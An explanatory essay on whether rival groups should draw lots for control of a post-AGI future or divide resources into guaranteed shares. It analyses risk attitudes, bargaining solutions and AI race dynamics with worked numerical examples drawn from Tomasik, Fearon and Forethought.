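# Drawing lots for control of the future or dividing it into guaranteed shares

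## The two arrangements and the question between them

Groups with different values could settle who governs the long-run future by holding a lottery or by guaranteeing each group a share. In the lottery, the groups agree on odds and make a random draw, and the winner then governs everything according to its own values. With guaranteed shares, each group receives a fixed fraction of the resources and uses it as it likes. The choice comes up in discussions of advanced AI because some researchers expect that whoever first builds machines far more capable than people could end up controlling nearly everything, first on Earth and later among the stars reachable from Earth. If they are right, rival groups have reason to ask whether they could agree beforehand on something better than a contest for that control.

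### Why one contest might settle control

Most contests for power have no permanent winner. Empires break up, and a party that loses one election can win the next. The argument that AI could change this is mainly about speed.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011), two researchers who study the risks of AI, considered the consequences of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and each generation designs its successor faster than people could. They compared this with the early nuclear age, when the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States had a monopoly for about four years and did not make it permanent. In an intelligence explosion, a rival only months behind the leader might be many technological generations behind. Shulman and Armstrong thought a gap that large could let the leader safely disarm even rivals with nuclear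 weapons, which a single new weapon would probably not make possible.

Other decisions could then become permanent too. The research organisation Forethought studies how advanced AI might shape the long-run future. Its paper *Beyond Existential Risk* lists things that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) might lock in, including a permanent world government and the allocation of resources beyond the solar system.

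None of this is certain, because Shulman and Armstrong's argument needs the speed-up to be large and specialists still dispute the military premise. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or would mostly give more actors destructive capabilities. In the second case, nobody would get total control, so there would be nothing to draw lots for. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* supports trying to put off any such settlement. It recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path, including decisions about the governance of space. Still, even a moderate chance of a decisive contest gives a group reason to care how it would end, because so much would be at stake.

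In a decisive contest to build powerful AI, each competitor has a reason to give up some safety for speed, because the winner would get the benefits of being first while an accident would hurt everyone. Shulman and Armstrong add that the competitors who worry least about the danger are the most likely to take the lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled such a race formally in *Racing to the precipice* and found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster. Two groups that despise each other's values can therefore still both prefer an agreement, because the race might destroy what they are competing for.

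### The draw, the division and the race

The exact definitions of the two arrangements start from a list of groups, a stock of resources, and a number for each group, with the numbers adding up to one.

In a *lottery over control*, a group with the number 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of winning the draw, and the winner's values determine how the whole stock is used. The winner may be generous to the losers, but the agreement does not require it. With a *guaranteed share*, the same group receives 30 percent of the stock whatever happens. It can use that share as it likes but has no say over anyone else's.

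Under both arrangements, only the groups on the list take part. Anyone left off it, such as future people, animals, or a small movement with no hope of winning a race, has neither a ticket nor a share and depends on a listed group caring about them. This affects how fair either arrangement could be, but it is no reason to choose one over the other.

The two arrangements are easiest to compare when each group's chance of winning the lottery equals the share it would get under division. A group with a 30 percent chance of getting everything can then expect the same amount on average as a group guaranteed 30 percent, but it risks getting nothing.

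A *winner-takes-all race* is also a gamble, but unlike the lottery, it has no agreed odds. The odds depend on money, talent, technology and luck, and the competitors may not know them. The race also uses up resources. The political scientist James Fearon described war as a "costly lottery" for this reason. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two sides bargain over 100 dollars. Either can start a fight that costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth an average of 30 dollars to each side: half of 100, less the 20. If they tossed a coin for the money instead, each would get an average of 50 dollars, and if they split it, each would get 50 for certain. Both peaceful methods save the 40 dollars that the two sides would lose by fighting, but they still have to choose between tossing the coin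 and splitting the money.

The usual reason to toss a coin for a prize is that it can't be divided. Fearon discusses the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, where the rival candidates could hardly have taken turns ruling. He suggests that random allocation could in principle help in such cases, and mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and avoid internal wars. Stars and energy are much easier to divide than a throne. A single AI system that ran everything, like a throne, would be hard to divide, unless its builders designed it to serve several groups at once.

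### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison between gambling on total control and settling for something less goes back to *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) by Brian Tomasik, a writer mainly concerned with reducing suffering. He says the essay draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, and he credits Shulman in particular with the point that risk aversion encourages cooperation. Tomasik also cites Fearon for the observation that two well-informed states should prefer negotiating a division roughly in line with each side's chance of winning to fighting a war.

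Tomasik imagines two ideologies racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. The sides are equally strong, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If complete victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat 0, the race is worth an average of 50 to each. The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least (insects, for instance), and to keep some of everything for the sake of diversity. Tomasik guesses that each side might find such a deal about 60 percent as good as complete victory, which would give each 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

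That calculation differs a little from a comparison between a lottery and a share. Tomasik deducts nothing for accidents or wasted effort in the race, so his 50 is the value of a lottery without those losses. His compromise is also a single joint plan for the whole world, and the extra 10 points come from the welfarists choosing methods that take little away from what the ecologists want. If the two sides had instead divided the world in half and run their halves separately, the result would have depended on how much each side values half of what it wants, and on how much the welfarists mind the suffering in the ecologists' half.

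Later in the essay, Tomasik considers dividing the universe. Factions could expand into different regions, or they could agree on one mixed plan and send it everywhere, which would stop any of them from cheating by colonising more than its share. He thinks either would be easiest to do before the first self-replicating probes leave. After that, distance would make bargaining slow. One round of talks at the centre of our supercluster of galaxies would take about 110 million years, including the time for messages to travel both ways. He also doubts that any settlement would last unless digital minds could keep the same goals for billions of years, which he expects to be very hard.

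Tomasik sees no way to keep the size of each group's share from depending on its power, though he would like to. A group will compare any offer with its *disagreement point*, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. In his example, that is 50 for each side. If the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning the race, it would be 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists, and the ecologists would refuse any agreement they valued at less than 80.

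The most direct recent treatment is Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Its main case is a deal between the United States and China, each of which has a 50 percent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to control all future resources. The two powers have to agree on a fixed division before either knows which would otherwise win, because a power that already knows it will win has little reason to share.

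An early deal has its own weakness, a *commitment problem*, in which everyone prefers the deal beforehand but someone will gain by breaking it later. For example, two colleagues who each buy a raffle ticket may promise to split a prize of 100 dollars. If one of them wins, keeping the promise costs the winner 50 dollars. Colleagues usually keep such promises because they have to go on working together, but a power that has just gained control of everything has no such reason to keep its promise.

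### Utility and attitudes to risk

To compare a gamble with a sure thing, a party needs a measure of how good each outcome is. A *utility function* provides one by assigning higher numbers to better outcomes. The *expected value* of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing has an expected value of 50 dollars (half of 100 plus half of 0). In the standard theory of rational choice, a party picks the option with the highest average utility, calculated the same way.

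People who agree about the dollars can still choose differently. Suppose three people are each offered either that coin toss or a sure 50 dollars. The first is stranded and needs 50 dollars for the last train home. Another 50 would be pleasant but much less important, so this person takes the sure amount. This person is *risk-averse*, because each further dollar adds less utility than the one before (a concave utility function, named for the shape of its graph). The second is collecting for a charity that can do equal good with every dollar, and doesn't mind which option comes. This person is *risk-neutral*, with a linear utility function. The third owes 100 dollars tonight and has no use for half of it, so this person takes the toss. This person is *risk-seeking*, because the later dollars add more utility than the earlier ones (a convex function).

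Simple formulas make the difference precise. The *certainty equivalent* in the last column is the guaranteed amount the person would value as much as the toss.

| Attitude to risk | Utility of an amount of money | Utility of a sure 50 dollars | Average utility of the toss | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | its square root | 7.1 | 5 | 25 dollars |
| Risk-neutral | the amount itself | 50 | 50 | 50 dollars |
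| Risk-seeking | its square | 2,500 | 5,000 | about 71 dollars |

Each person's utilities are on a separate scale, so a reader can compare them only within a row. The certainty equivalents are in dollars, so a reader can also compare them across rows. The risk-averse person would give up the toss for anything above 25 dollars, and the risk-seeking person would want at least 71.

As Fearon notes, an attitude to risk has meaning only relative to an underlying measure such as money or territory. Someone can be risk-averse about their salary and risk-neutral about the number of lives a charity saves. For control of the future, the relevant measure is the resources a group would control, in amounts larger than anyone has ever owned.

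### Before and after the draw

Suppose two friends toss a coin for a concert ticket worth 80 dollars. Before the toss, or *ex ante*, they are equal, since each has a chance worth 40 dollars on average. After the toss, or *ex post*, one has the ticket and the other has nothing. A lottery over control with even odds also makes the parties equal before the draw and unequal after it, on a far larger scale. With equal guaranteed shares, they are equal at both times.

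Regret also depends on when someone is asked about it. Suppose a homeowner pays 12 dollars to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 dollars. In 99 cases out of 100 the homeowner gets nothing back, but the purchase may still have been sensible. Forethought distinguishes this ordinary regret from an ex ante mistake, in which the reasoning was poor regardless of the outcome. A group might accept a tiny share of the future because it cannot think what it would do with more, then find many uses for more after much further reflection. Waiting would protect the group from that error, but it would also remove the uncertainty that makes the bargain possible, just as a homeowner cannot buy insurance against damage that has already happened.

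### Two groups and a hundred units

Most of the reasoning below uses one example. Groups A and B have different values, and 100 units of resources are at stake. Without a deal, each group has an even chance of controlling everything. Under the lottery, they toss a fair coin and the winner controls all 100 units. With guaranteed shares, each group controls 50 units. We assume at first that each group cares only about what happens with the resources it controls. Tomasik's animal welfarists show that this assumption is artificial, but it separates the effect of risk from the effect of objecting to how the other group uses its resources.

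A race would be worse for both groups than the coin toss. If it carried, for example, a one-in-five chance of an accident that destroyed the whole prize, each group's chance of control would fall from 50 to 40 percent. Both could gain from an agreement but would still have to choose which one.

The first test of the two arrangements is which one A and B themselves prefer. That depends on how each values 50 units against an even chance of 100, and in this simplified case a risk-neutral group has no preference. An outsider could instead ask whether a future under one set of values would have more or less total value, on average, than a future divided in half. A third test is fairness. An equal chance and an equal share both treat the groups equally in a sense, but the loser of the draw may not consider them equivalent. The last test is whether both groups would keep to the deal when the loser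 of the draw has to hand over everything, or when one shareholder has become strong enough to take the other's half.

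## Which arrangement a party prefers, given its attitude to risk

Whether groups A and B prefer to toss a coin for all 100 units or take 50 each depends on the shapes of their utility functions. The simplest shape is a straight line.

### Groups that value every unit equally

Suppose a group that controls a fraction x of the resources has utility u(x) = x. A lottery that gives it everything with probability p and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. A guaranteed share of size p also has utility p. The group is therefore indifferent between the lottery and the guaranteed share for every p, whether 1 percent or 99 percent.

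Tomasik imagines two agents, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many staples as possible. The paperclip maker has twice the staple maker's power, so it would win a fight for everything two times in three. If they compromise in proportion to their power, two-thirds of the resources go to paperclips and one-third to staples. Both agents are indifferent between that split and a draw with the same odds, because under either one the expected number of paperclips is two-thirds of the maximum and the expected number of staples is one-third of the maximum.

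The example leaves out everything else that could favour one arrangement. Neither agent cares what the other makes, every unit suits both equally well (so they have nothing to trade), and fighting uses up no resources. At least one agent will prefer one arrangement if any of these assumptions changes, or if either utility function is even slightly curved.

A linear group would give up a guaranteed tenth of the future for a ten-percentage-point increase in its chance of controlling all of it, and it would accept any mixture of guaranteed shares and chances with the same average share. This flexibility helps a great deal when the other side dislikes risk.

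### Groups that want everything or nothing

Suppose a group's utility is the square of its share, u(x) = x². Half the resources for certain give it a utility of 0.25, and an even chance of everything gives it an expected utility of 0.5, so it prefers the lottery. Its certainty equivalent is about 71 percent of the resources, just as the debtor's was about 71 dollars in the coin toss for 100 dollars.

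Tomasik gives the example of an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. This agent would want to build one enormous brain out of all the matter it could reach, and with half the matter it could make a brain only a quarter as good. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

If A and B are both like this, each needs at least 71 units to give up the coin toss, so no division of the 100 units can satisfy both. Uneven odds don't help. If A has an 80 percent chance and B has a 20 percent chance, they need about 89 and 45 units.

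Two such groups would even choose a dangerous race over an equal division. A race with a one-in-five risk of an accident is worth 0.4 to each group, while a guaranteed half is worth 0.25. They would prefer the equal division only if the risk of an accident exceeded one in two. They would prefer the coin toss to the race at any level of accident risk, so anyone hoping to stop them from racing would do better to offer a lottery than an equal division.

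### Two powers with diminishing returns

Forethought assumes the opposite kind of curve in its example of a deal between the United States and China. Each power now controls 10 units of resources. Whichever gains a decisive strategic advantage will control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each power's utility is the logarithm (to base 10) of its resources, so every tenfold increase adds one point of utility, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

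Winning is therefore worth 4 points and losing 0. At even odds, the race is worth an average of 2 points to each power. A sure 100 units is also worth 2 points, so the race's certainty equivalent is 100 units. An equal division would give each power 5,000 units, which is fifty times as much and worth about 3.7 points.

The two powers together need only 200 units to be as well off as they would be in the race. The other 9,800 are a surplus that they can divide however they like. When one power is ahead, it wants more. A power with a chance p of winning has a certainty equivalent of 10 to the power 4p, which gives these figures:

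| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the other power will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both powers will accept an equal division as long as each has between about an 8 and a 92 percent chance of winning the race. Outside that range, they can still find a division that both prefer to the race, but it will be unequal. A leader with a 99 percent chance of winning will insist on at least 91 percent of the resources, and its rival would settle for about 0.01 percent.

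The size of these gains depends heavily on what the loser keeps. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the square root of the product of the two outcomes. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the race would be worth 1,000 units to each power instead of 100. If the loser kept nothing, a power with this utility function would refuse the gamble however good the odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Such a refusal is hard to believe of any real government. Square-root utility, which implies less aversion to risk, still favours the division, but by less. Each power would then value the race at about 2,550 units, roughly half of what the equal division offers.

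Although these powers are risk-averse, both would still rather race than freeze their present holdings, because each starts with 10 units and values the race at 100.

Forethought also proves that, in this model, waiting for more information never increases the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds, provided both powers update rationally on the same evidence. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance today, and news next year will move its chance to either 70 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The surplus today is about 8,410 units. It would rise to about 9,350 if the chance fell to 70 percent and drop to about 6,020 if the chance rose to 90 percent, so the expected surplus after waiting is about 7,680.

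That drop makes waiting look worse than it is. The powers still have 10,000 units to divide, and the missing surplus mostly goes to whichever has become stronger. If they always split the surplus equally, a deal today would give the United States about 5,790 units and China about 4,210. By waiting, the United States would face an even gamble between 5,310 and 6,990 units, which it values at about 6,090. China would face an even gamble between 4,690 and 3,010, which it values at about 3,760. So the leader has a reason to wait and the weaker side has a reason to settle early, as Forethought argues. China could avoid the delay by offering the United States 6,150 units today and keeping 3,850, which both would prefer to waiting. In this example, settling early gains the two powers a total of about 150 units out of 10,000.

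### What risk aversion costs in a negotiation

Suppose group B has logarithmic utility and group A has linear utility, with the same prizes and even odds. B will still accept anything above 100 units. A values the race at 5,000.5 units, the average of 10,000 and 1. Any division that gives B more than 100 but less than about 5,000 units leaves both better off than racing. Where they settle in that range depends on how they bargain.

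Economists often answer such questions with the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility over their disagreement points. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, list the four conditions that only this solution meets. No other deal may be better for both sides, and sides in identical positions must do equally well. The chosen deal must also stay the same if deals the sides would not have picked are removed, or if a side's utility is measured on a different scale.

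If B receives y units, A's gain is (10,000 − y) − 5,000.5 and B's gain is log(y) − 2. The product peaks when B gets about 1,380 units:

| B's units | A's units | A's gain | B's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9,500 | 4,499.5 | 0.70 | 3,145 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3,999.5 | 1.00 | 4,000 |
| 1,380 | 8,620 | 3,619.5 | 1.14 | 4,126 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,999.5 | 1.30 | 3,902 |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 1,999.5 | 1.48 | 2,954 |

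B would have received 5,000 units against another logarithmic group, but it gets only 1,380 here because its opponent minds the race much less than B does. B still gains from the deal, since it values the race at only 100 units. Using a different bargaining rule makes little difference. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a well-known alternative that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain, would give B about 1,560 units.

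A linear group can also gain by trading with a risk-averse one when nobody knows how large the total will be, since a fixed share of an uncertain total is still a gamble. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie has linear utility and Bob has logarithmic utility, and each owns half of a total that is equally likely to be 200 units or 20. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the total is large and Annie will pay Bob 8 if it is small. Both prefer this to fixed halves. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66, and Bob's certainty equivalent rises from about 31.6 units to 35.5, even though he gives up units on average. He gets 35 percent of the large total or 90 percent of the small one.

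B's weak position fits a general pattern. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent. Rausser and Simon (2016) restate the result for both bargaining rules in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. The usual explanation is that talks can break down, and the side that fears a breakdown more will concede more to prevent it.

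The original theorem concerns bargainers who know what they'll get if the talks fail. Here, failure leads to a race, which is a gamble. Li, Sun and colleagues examine this case in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*, for pairs of utility functions with a common shape. They find that when the agreement is certain and the alternative is risky, greater risk aversion on one side always helps the other. The more risk-averse side is more willing to concede. It also values the race less, which leaves a larger surplus to bargain over.

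Rausser and Simon show that the 1981 result is more fragile than economists had assumed. A bargainer's strength depends on its attitude to gambles that include a breakdown or some comparably bad outcome. One bargainer can be more averse than another to every other gamble and still be the tougher of the two against all opponents. So a government that would hate a gamble between getting 60 percent of the stars and getting 80 percent is not necessarily a weak negotiator. It is more likely to be weak if it especially dreads ending up with almost nothing.

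The advantage can also shift to the more risk-averse player when the agreement is a lottery that might leave a player worse off than no agreement (Roth and Rothblum, 1982, *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*). A risk-averse player needs better terms before it will accept such a lottery, so its caution can help it.

For example, suppose control of the future can't be divided and each group will safely keep its 10 units if the talks fail. The only possible deal is a draw in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser drops to 1. B, whose utility is logarithmic, needs at least a 25 percent chance of winning before it will give up its safe 10 units. A, whose utility is linear, would accept a chance of about 0.09 percent. The Nash bargaining solution gives B a 62 percent chance of winning and A 38 percent, whereas two groups with the same utility function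 would get even odds. B's risk aversion helps it here because it can safely keep what it has without a deal. In the earlier negotiation, where the alternative to a deal was a race, the same risk aversion left B with about 14 percent of the resources.

*On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* reports another exception, in a model where two sides take turns making offers and both value a later settlement less than an earlier one. Risk aversion can increase a bargainer's payoff there too. A group that expects to negotiate over the future therefore can't assume that its caution will hurt its payoff unless it knows what form the talks will take.

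### When a lottery widens the choice

A graph helps show when a lottery offers something that no division can. A's utility runs along the bottom and B's up the side, each from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The outcome is at the bottom right corner if A gets everything and at the top left if B does.

Every lottery over control lies on the straight line between those two corners, because a draw gives each group an average of winning and losing. The even draw is at the midpoint, worth 0.5 to each group. A race with a one-in-five risk of destroying the prize falls below the line, at 0.4 for each group.

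Guaranteed shares also trace a path from one corner to the other, as A's share rises from nothing to everything. For two linear groups, the path is the same straight line. For two groups with square-root utility, half the resources are worth 0.71 to each, so the path bulges outwards, and for every lottery there is some division that both groups prefer. Tomasik draws the same picture for his deep ecologists and animal welfarists, with a straight line for fighting and a bulging curve for compromise. If the ecologists would win a fight 80 percent of the time, his version of the Nash bargaining solution gives them about 88 points out of 100 and the welfarists about 34. Compared with fighting, the ecologists gain 8 points and the welfarists gain 14, even though the welfarists have less power.

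For two groups whose utility is the square of their share, half the resources are worth only 0.25 to each, so the path curves inwards. Lotteries let them reach the whole area between the path and the straight line. Volij and Winter note that if two people who like risk bargain over a dollar, the Nash bargaining solution gives each an even chance of the whole dollar, however much either likes risk. Two people who dislike risk will divide the dollar.

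When the parties have opposite attitudes to risk, the best deal can be a draw in which the loser still gets something. Suppose A has squared utility and B has square-root utility. As A's share grows, the path of their utilities sags until A has two-thirds of the resources and bulges after that. They could agree on a 70 percent chance that A gets eight-ninths of the resources and B gets the remaining ninth, and a 30 percent chance that B gets everything. A values this draw as much as a sure 74 units out of 100. B's expected utility from the draw is 0.53, slightly more than the 0.51 it would get from the other 26 units. B dislikes risk but still prefers the draw because A likes risk enough to accept an average of 62 units instead of 74, and B gets the difference.

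### Caution that does not come from the curve

All these calculations use expected utility theory, in which a party can be cautious only if its utility function is concave. Some other theories also let a party be cautious in how it weighs probabilities. The economist John Quiggin proposed one in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak developed another in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In both, a party ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and may give the worse ones weights greater than their probabilities.

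If the only outcomes are winning everything and getting nothing, the party multiplies the utility of winning by some function of its chance of winning, p, instead of by p itself. A cautious party might use p squared, which gives an even chance a weight of 0.25. If its utility is linear, it would then value an even chance of 100 units at 25 units.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that it can be reasonable to prefer a guaranteed amount of a good to a gamble that is worth more on average. He imagines someone for whom every extra unit of the good, such as a year of healthy life, adds the same utility. Most people, he says, would allow this person to take 30 units for certain over a 50% chance of 100, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. If he is right, a group that believes twice the resources are exactly twice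 as good need not be indifferent between a lottery and a guaranteed share of the same average size, and could reasonably prefer the share.

In an all-or-nothing draw, nobody could tell this kind of caution from the ordinary kind. A party that values units linearly but squares its chances and a party with square-root utility both value an even chance of 100 units at 25. Their valuations differ once the loser keeps something. If each party already has 100 units that it can't lose, and the toss is for another 100, the party with square-root utility values the toss at about 46 extra units, while the party that squares its chances still values it at 25. A guaranteed minimum would therefore make a lottery much more attractive, but only to the party with square-root utility.

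The two kinds of caution can also affect bargaining differently. Volij and Winter apply the Nash bargaining solution to the economist Menahem Yaari's theory, in which utility is always linear and only the weights on chances vary. Two risk-averse people who will get nothing if they disagree then split a dollar equally, however cautious either of them is. But if disagreement leads to a race, caution is again a disadvantage. Suppose the winner of an even race gets 10,000 units and the loser nothing. One party's weights on chances lead it to value the race at 2,500 units, while the other party is neutral to risk and values it at 5,000. The cautious party would settle for 3,750. If its caution came from square-root utility instead, it would still value the race at 2,500 and would settle for about 3,690. Nearly all of the disadvantage therefore comes from how little the cautious party values the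 race, whatever the source of its caution.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to weight chances in this way. Defenders of expected utility argue that what happens if a coin lands heads should not affect how much the tails outcome counts. One common argument for going by averages has little force for a single draw over the whole future, because it relies on gains and losses evening out over many gambles, as they do for an insurer with thousands of customers.

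Pettigrew points out that a moral theory can rank outcomes without specifying how to choose between gambles on them. He discusses filling this gap with either the choosers' own attitudes to risk or the combined attitudes of everyone their choice will affect. He expects the combined attitude to be quite risk-averse, because most populations are. A group that used the combined attitude to choose for billions of people would lean towards a guaranteed share, even if its own values were linear.

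By the same reasoning, a sufficiently risk-averse person who aims to maximise total human happiness might want to hasten human extinction, because it would rule out a small chance of a long and miserable future. Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as a reason to reject the moral premises, but he takes no position himself. A reader could equally well reject the attitude to risk.

### Groups that disagree about the odds

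So far, both sides have had the same estimate of who would win the race. Suppose instead that A and B have linear utility and each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each values the race at 70 units, so each will reject both a fair coin toss and an equal share. No other division will work either, because together they want 140 units and only 100 are available. Tomasik suggests this is one reason animals sometimes fight over a prize that they could have divided according to their strength.

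Tomasik also suggests that the problem might shrink for very rational agents, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence and revise its own until the two matched. But each side has an incentive to mislead the other about its strength. A group may also hold out because it expects to grow. He compares this to founders deciding whether to sell a young company. The discount website Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and by 2012 its market value had fallen below that.

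The two linear groups can disagree somewhat about who would win a race and still both prefer to divide the prize, because the race might destroy it. If both put the chance of destruction at one in five, each will take a guaranteed 50 units as long as neither puts its chance of winning an accident-free race above 62.5 percent.

Risk aversion makes parties much more willing to divide the future, but not to draw lots for it. In Forethought's example, each power could be 90 percent sure of winning the race and still accept an equal share, because 5,000 units are worth 3.7 points to it and the race only 3.6. At that level of confidence, neither would accept a fair coin toss for control, which is worth 2 points.

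## Who is risk-averse about resources on a cosmic scale

A party's utility curve depends on what it would do with the resources. A government that would fight hard for a tenth of its territory may care less about a tenth of the galaxies, since most of what people want today would use almost none of them.

### Wants that a few stars would satisfy

Tomasik gives the example of an egoist who wants to create one immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten as backups, and for whom further copies would add little. He thinks similarly few resources would satisfy people who mainly want humanity to survive. By his figures, humanity used about 10 terawatts in the 1970s, the sun produces about 40 trillion times as much, and our supercluster of galaxies has about 200 trillion stars. Someone who only wanted to keep Earth as it is would need one of those stars.

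If the roughly 8 billion people alive today divided those stars equally, each would get about 25,000. In a lottery with equal odds, each would instead have a one in 8 billion chance of getting all 200 trillion. The average is the same, but an equal share would easily provide enough resources for the egoist's copy, while the lottery would almost certainly leave her depending on a stranger's generosity.

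Tomasik compares this kind of compromise to insurance. Egoists could bargain as a group, which would take less effort than negotiating with each of them separately.

A linear party on the other side can gain a lot from such a deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a hypothetical society in which most people have common-sense moral views and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia while the minority took every other reachable galaxy, and both would get a future close to the best they could imagine. By Tomasik's star counts, the Milky Way holds at most 0.2 percent of the stars in the supercluster alone.

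This reasoning works even if a party always wants more, provided the total grows enough. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, the United States and China each start with 10 units. Getting half of the 10,000 units at stake would raise a power's utility by 2.7 points and getting all of them would raise it by 3, so an equal share provides 90 percent of the improvement that total victory would. The engineer Eric Drexler calls futures in which nearly everyone does far better than today "Paretotopian," and he has argued that such prospects give rivals a reason to cooperate.

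The evidence that people have such preferences is thin. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon mentions a choice between a happy life in the United States for certain and a 10 percent chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (a 1 followed by 100 zeros). Apparently most people choose the ordinary life. Salamon says she wouldn't, but she expects nearly anyone would if the chance of the superhuman existence were small enough, such as one in 10^20. But people may choose the ordinary life because they doubt that the superhuman being would still be them, and a choice about one's own life is a poor guide to what one would want done with a galaxy's resources.

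### What people would want after that

An egoist with 25,000 stars has nearly all of them left over after making her copies. Forethought argues that the wants that level off most slowly will determine how such leftovers are used. Most people have some wants that level off quickly, such as comfort, and others that level off slowly or not at all, which might include helping strangers. Someone with little money spends it mainly on the first kind, but someone with galaxies would soon run out of ways to do that and could spend almost everything on the second kind, even if she cared about it only weakly.

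Suppose a woman's utility from spending c units on herself is the natural logarithm of 1 + c, and each unit she spends on a favourite cause adds 0.001. The next unit she spends on herself adds 1/(1 + c), which falls to 0.001 when c reaches 999. She therefore keeps the first 999 units and gives every later one to the cause. If she had a million units, the cause would get 99.9 percent of them.

Her attitude to a coin toss for everything changes as the total grows:

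| Total at stake | Equal share | Sure amount she values as much as the toss | That amount as a fraction of the equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 2,050 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | about 497,000 | 99% |

She always prefers the equal share, but with a million units at stake she would give up less than 1 percent of that share to avoid the toss. If she already had 999 units that she couldn't lose, she wouldn't care which arrangement she got. The egoist who wants only ten copies is different, because she wants nothing more once she has them. Much of the disagreement about who is risk-averse on a cosmic scale is about how many people have a want that never levels off, and how strong that want is.

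Forethought points out that selfish preferences can be linear in resources too. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Others may have an ideology whose demands never run out, or care about rank, such as having more galactic-scale art installations than a rival. So people could become less risk-averse as they get wealthier without becoming kinder.

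According to Forethought, billionaires own about $16 trillion. If they earn a real return of 5 percent, they can spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital, and they give away about $50 billion, or around 6 percent of that income. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not much increase the fraction that people spend on altruism.

The 6 percent depends on the assumed return, and a return of 3 percent would make it about 10 percent. Some billionaires may also plan to give much more later or in their wills. More importantly, they don't spend the other 94 percent on themselves. Much of it stays invested in companies they control, which could reflect a desire for control or rank that has no natural limit. No billionaire has come close to running out of things on Earth to buy, either. So the figures are evidence about whether rich people's open-ended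 wants are altruistic, but very little evidence about whether they have such wants.

Forethought also makes a rough guess that if one person in N has the relevant altruistic preferences when groups come to bargain, about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences will have them. If all these altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of the population has linear preferences, whether altruistic or not. The other nine-tenths would have good reason to want guaranteed shares and might be content with small ones.

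That fraction could rise. Forethought suggests that long reflection with the help of superintelligent advisers might lead more people to linear views. People who care as much about the distant future as about today also tend to save more, so people with those values might gradually control more of the world's wealth. An early settlement would leave little time for this.

The date of the bargain also matters because people with both kinds of want might now accept a deal that mainly satisfies the ones that level off quickly. Once they are rich enough to satisfy those wants anyway, they have only their linear wants left to bargain over, and satisfying those takes far more resources.

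### When half is not enough

Some projects are useless unless they are finished. A group with such a project prefers a guaranteed share if the share is large enough to finish it, and a lottery if it isn't. If the project takes 60 of the 100 units, a guaranteed 50 is worthless to the group, while a coin toss gives it an even chance of success. If the project takes 40 units, the guaranteed 50 is enough and the group has no reason to gamble. Tomasik's egoist also has an all-or-nothing project, but hers needs so few resources that nearly any share is enough.

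Economies of scale have a similar effect. If a group must spend its first 20 units on fixed costs such as defence and administration, a guaranteed 50 units leaves it 30 to spend on what it values. A coin toss for all 100 gives it an even chance of 80 or nothing, an average of 40, so it prefers the toss.

Few real aims seem likely to work like this across galaxies. Most projects would need only a tiny fraction of one galaxy's resources to get started. Signals also take millions of years to cross the supercluster, so a project that needed all of it at once would be very slow to coordinate. The clearest exception is a moral or aesthetic view on which value grows faster than size, like the one about enormous brains that Tomasik discusses.

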